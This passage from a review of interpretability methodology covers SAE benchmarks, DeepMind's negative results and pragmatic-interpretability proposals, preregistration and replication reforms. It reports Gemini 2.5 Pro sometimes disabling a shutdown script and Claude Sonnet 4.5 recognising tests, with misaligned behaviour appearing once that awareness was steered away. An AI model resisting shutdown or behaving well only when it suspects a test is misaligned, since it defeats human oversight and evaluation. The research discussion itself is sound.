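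With plenty of balanced data, the practitioner would have picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average score fell slightly. SAEs didn't raise the average when data was scarce or one answer was much rarer than the other. They didn't beat ordinary logistic regression when some training labels were wrong, and did worse than it when the test texts differed from the training texts. One feature scored 0.99 at detecting the phrase "living room" in English, but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the texts into French.

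In October 2024, Anthropic researchers reported a small advantage for SAE classifiers on one dataset. They used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, while Kantamneni and colleagues at first looked only at the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues switched to the highest activation, the share of datasets on which the SAE won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. They then let the ordinary classifier use the whole text too, by learning which tokens to focus on, and the SAE's share fell to 8.7%. More than half of the apparent wins therefore depended on a weak baseline, although the comparison covered at most 60 datasets, so the drop amounts to only a handful of them.

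### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similar results on a task more obviously important for safety. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise users who want help with something harmful. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get around a model's refusals. The team tested the classifiers on new datasets and new jailbreaks, where they expected a classifier using a few readable features to be less likely than a full probe to rely on accidental patterns.

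Instead, an ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, while no single SAE feature could even fit the training data. A classifier with about 20 features could fit it, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. The SAE had also lost relevant information, since a linear probe trained on its reconstruction of the activations scored lower, by less than 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on conversations closed only about half of the gap between the best single feature and the probe.

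No method could have beaten 0.999 by a meaningful amount, so SAEs could at best match the probe in this experiment. The probe had also benefited from an SAE. While checking an early version of the data, the team saw that one of the best SAE features for telling harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and only the harmless prompts included questions. The team removed differences of this kind before the comparison. Without the SAE, the probe might have learned to rely on question marks. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find similar flaws in their own datasets, but then showed that logistic regression could reveal them too.

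This, together with the results of Wu and Kantamneni, persuaded the team to give SAE research a lower priority. Smith and colleagues thought the field had invested too much in SAEs, though they didn't call them useless. A practical test can therefore change what a large laboratory works on, which most of the controls in this report are not known to have done.

All three comparisons did not appear until 16 to 18 months after the first SAE papers, about as late as the random-network test on larger language models. Prompts, linear probes and finetuning all existed in 2023, so there was no technical obstacle to making the comparisons sooner.

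### The pragmatic vision

In early December 2025, the DeepMind team based general advice on this experience in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs, and thought it would have progressed faster by measuring practical results instead of how accurately a sparse set of features reconstructs the activations. It now wanted to stop trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and work on problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI.

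The central idea is a proxy task, an objective test on today's models that tracks progress towards a more distant goal. If the goal is to catch future models that hide their intentions, a proxy task might be to find a hidden objective that other researchers have trained into a current model. Curiosity can still drive a project, but the team sets a time limit, usually aiming for a sign of success within two weeks, and then looks for a task where the findings help. The essay's summary also recommends trying the simplest methods first and adding complexity only when they fail.

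In an example from the team's own work, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was going to shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that it was confused by two incompatible instructions, to finish some maths problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

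Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but the model had become good at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, pointed out that this simple method had worked better than more complex ones. But steering can also damage a model, which may make it misbehave for unrelated reasons. The 8% is evidence that test awareness had been suppressing misaligned behaviour only if subtracting random directions of the same size has less effect, so a practical task still needs a control.

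Practical tasks require fairly little money and computing time. The examples in AxBench cost less than $0.00006 each to generate, and Jørgensen and Hansen could run their experiment for most Stack Exchange sites within a day on one server. Making the alternatives as good as possible takes the most time. Researchers can do this without waiting for a journal or conference to change its rules.

### When useful methods give false explanations

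*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is a reply to the DeepMind team. Its main objection is that if interpretability methods have to beat methods that ignore a model's internals, only the ones that raise a score will survive, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

Several case histories support this. ROME's edits changed a model's answers, and so did Makelov and colleagues' patches in a layer with random weights. An engineer might be happy with either result, but neither showed where the model normally stores the information.

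A true explanation can also fail a practical test. Developers train language models to follow instructions, so prompting is hard to beat even for someone who has found exactly the right direction. Jørgensen and Hansen therefore consider the comparison with prompting somewhat unfair. The comparison is fair for deciding which method an engineer should use, but losing to a prompt is only weak evidence that an SAE feature is not real.

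The DeepMind team answers that a proxy task can itself test understanding. For example, a researcher could derive a prediction from an explanation and check it, or try to extract a hidden goal from a model. This is a good answer, but such tasks closely resemble the tests with planted behaviours and share their weaknesses. The team also warns that people can optimise for a proxy task until it stops measuring what they care about. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model writes "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and miss every serious deception.

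Some readers objected to the whole approach, and one commenter doubted that Newton or Darwin could have said in advance how their work would be useful. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagree about how many. It thinks the field already has too much curiosity-driven research because researchers enjoy doing it.

### Preregistration and registered reports

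Before running a preregistered study, researchers file a dated plan that states what they expect to find and how they will analyse the data. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan before there are any results. If the journal accepts the plan, it agrees to publish the results whether or not they support the hypothesis.

For a circuit study, the plan could specify the prompts, the type of ablation, the score, the number of random circuits for comparison and the smallest difference that would count as a success. This would keep the researchers from switching from probabilities to log-probabilities after seeing which looked better. It would also address much of Lee and colleagues' complaint about interventions made without stating the expected effects in advance.

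Only registered reports are likely to do much about a missing control, because reviewers read the plan before the study is run. Someone who has never heard that SAEs find readable features in random networks could preregister an SAE study without including a random network for comparison. A reviewer who knows about the problem could ask for the comparison while it is still easy to add.

Van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer proposed both practices for language research in *Preregistering NLP research* (2021), which includes sets of questions for different kinds of study. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux discussed the objections in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023), including that preregistration might push researchers towards safe questions and that they might write down their hypotheses after seeing the results. Writing hypotheses afterwards is a particular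 problem for interpretability, because its experiments can be much quicker and easier to hide than a clinical trial. A researcher could ablate a few attention heads in GPT-2 in an afternoon and file the plan the next day.

The best evidence comes from psychology. In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Scheel, Schijen and Lakens found that 96% of ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. It is hard to believe that psychologists' hypotheses are correct 96% of the time, but the format probably explains only part of the difference, because researchers may choose registered reports when they are less sure of the answer.

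Some interpretability researchers have preregistered studies of how people use explanations. In one such study, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested how 3,800 people used models that predict the prices of flats. People who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output, but seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing its large mistakes. Preregistration still seems rare for claims about what happens inside a network.

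Individual researchers can start preregistering their studies at any time, and it requires little work beyond writing a plan. Registered reports require journals or conferences to review each study twice, which is awkward in a field where many papers go to conferences with fixed deadlines.

### Stating the assumptions behind causal claims

Lin and Liu, whose audit found no section on assumptions in any of ten papers, want to borrow a habit from economics. Economists who claim that one thing causes another usually state what must be true for their data to show it, so that critics know what to attack. Lin and Liu propose five requirements for interpretability papers:

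1. The abstract makes clear whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.
2. If it claims a cause, it names the strategy for establishing one.
3. The main text has a numbered list of assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the researchers run a test, work out how the conclusions would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
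5. They discuss what would remain of the conclusions if the key assumptions failed.

Lin and Liu apply this to Wang and colleagues' indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues would have had to assume that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't open pathways the model normally leaves unused, and that the difference between the two names' scores captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu would have wanted tests of the first two assumptions.

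The paper anticipates the objection that interpretability is engineering rather than causal science, and replies that engineers can avoid the requirements by not using causal language. Another worry is that researchers will paste the same paragraph into every paper, so reviewers would need guidance on how to tell a serious list of assumptions from an empty one. The fourth requirement makes an empty list too easy to write, because researchers can satisfy it by saying what evidence would count against an assumption without looking for that evidence.

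The proposal requires little extra work unless researchers choose to run the tests. Conferences such as NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML would have to add it to the checklists that researchers already complete when they submit a paper. There is no evidence yet that it works. Lin and Liu could list unused pathways as a danger because Makelov and colleagues had already demonstrated one, but Wang and colleagues might not have thought of this danger in 2022. Stating assumptions is therefore more likely to shorten the adoption lag, by reminding researchers of known problems, than to make them test a new kind of claim sooner.

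### A checklist for explainability papers

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose a shorter checklist for explainability in general. They would ask whether a paper:

- defines precisely what it is trying to explain, and for whom
- makes a main claim that some experiment could refute
- tests faithfulness in a way that suits that aim
- describes a concrete use, rather than a vague benefit such as "helps trust"
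- tests the explanations with people in the intended setting, or with a measure that someone has validated for that task.

They concede that perhaps no single paper meets all five criteria, but for each criterion they give examples of papers that meet it. They also want reviewers to treat a good evaluation as a contribution in its own right, which might encourage testing more than the checklist does.

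The second and third criteria address the validation lag directly, but a paper can easily appear to meet them. It can claim a faithfulness test, as many already do, without running one that a bad explanation would fail. A more specific criterion, such as whether the researchers ran their method on a network with random weights, would be harder to fake, but it would go out of date faster and wouldn't suit every paper.

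Experience in biology suggests that a reporting standard isn't enough. Lan and colleagues cite MIAME, a 2001 standard for experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once, as a precedent for interpretability. *Repeatability of published microarray gene expression analyses* (Ioannidis and colleagues, 2009) reports an attempt to repeat analyses from 18 *Nature Genetics* papers on such experiments. Two could be reproduced, and six more could be reproduced partly or with discrepancies. The other ten could not, mostly because the data weren't available, although the standard had specified years earlier what researchers should provide.

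### Continuous review

Lan and colleagues want review of a paper to continue after publication. Their main example is a disagreement about how small networks learn group operations. In one such operation, the network receives two of the 120 possible reorderings of five objects and must output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

In February 2023, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that the network turns each reordering into a matrix and multiplies the matrices. That December, Stander and colleagues concluded that it sorts the reorderings into classes, for instance by where one particular object ends up. In October 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure that both papers had missed and used it to partly reconcile the two explanations. Lan and colleagues say that both earlier accounts are partly right but are hard to compare because they used different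 experimental methods.

The third paper's researchers also tested their explanation unusually strictly, by turning it into a proof about how accurate a network must be. For 45% of the networks they trained on the five-object task, the proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. The episode took 20 months, even though peer reviewers had approved the first two papers.

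Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers could post criticisms, failed replications and partial results too small for a paper. Much of this is now scattered across forum threads, chat servers and private messages. Users would gradually turn the most useful lessons into guidelines. The platform would also record which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on, and warn anyone following a claim if one of these turned out to be false.

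The platform probably would not have settled the dispute about group operations much sooner. Comments could have drawn attention to the conflict, but someone would still have had to do the new mathematics. The platform looks more useful for smaller discoveries, such as Huang's finding that some code ablated the wrong part of the network. Other researchers may still be using such code, and a warning could reach them before they publish.

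The platform would need software, moderators and, above all, active users, and Lan and colleagues have none yet. They know that checking others' work brings little prestige, and hope that public records of reviews and replications will help the careers of those who do it. Some researchers fear that standards will stifle new ideas, so Lan and colleagues want the guidelines to be minimal and open to revision. They note that researchers already discuss each other's work on the forum LessWrong, but they have no evidence that a dedicated platform would attract more people or catch more errors.

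### Replication groups

The group Second Look Research aims to produce open-source replications of interpretability and AI safety research. Lan and colleagues mention this aim but give no results, so we cannot judge here whether the group has made a difference.

So far, researchers have mostly repeated experiments because they disagreed with a prominent claim or wanted to build on it. Within weeks, inneratom-ai followed up on Goodfire's neuron study, but few papers get that attention. A dedicated group could replicate papers chosen at random, which would also give the field its first reasonable estimate of how often interpretability results fail to replicate.

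Repeating a study unchanged wouldn't have exposed most of the failures in the case histories. Anyone who reran guided backpropagation on the same network would have got the same convincing maps. A replication group would have to add the controls that the original researchers left out, and it would need funding for work that may produce no new discovery.

### Models built so that explanations can be checked

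In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024), Madsen and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't have to choose between models simple enough to understand and hard-to-verify explanations of ordinary models. One alternative they propose is to train a model so that it is easy to measure whether an explanation of it is faithful.

They had already built such models for classifying text. If a method correctly identifies the words that led to an answer, hiding those words should make the model's performance worse. But text with hidden words is as unfamiliar to an ordinary model as images with deleted pixels. Retraining, as in Hooker and colleagues' test, produces a different model from the one the researchers want to explain.

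In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023), Madsen, Reddy and Chandar hid random words while finetuning a model. Texts with missing words then resembled its training data, so the researchers could test an explanation on the same model without retraining. They did this for 16 datasets, used a statistical test to check that the altered texts did resemble the training data, and compared nine ways of scoring the importance of words. Scoring methods that themselves work by hiding words became consistently more faithful. Because each check took little computation, the researchers could also search directly for the most faithful explanation.

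Unlike most of the proposed rules, this one comes with experiments on the models it is meant for. But it covers only claims about which words in the input matter, and doesn't help test a circuit or an SAE feature. Developers would also have to adopt it during training, and they have little reason to do so unless customers or regulators ask for explanations to check. An auditor who receives a finished model can finetune a copy in this way, but would then be explaining the copy rather than the original model.
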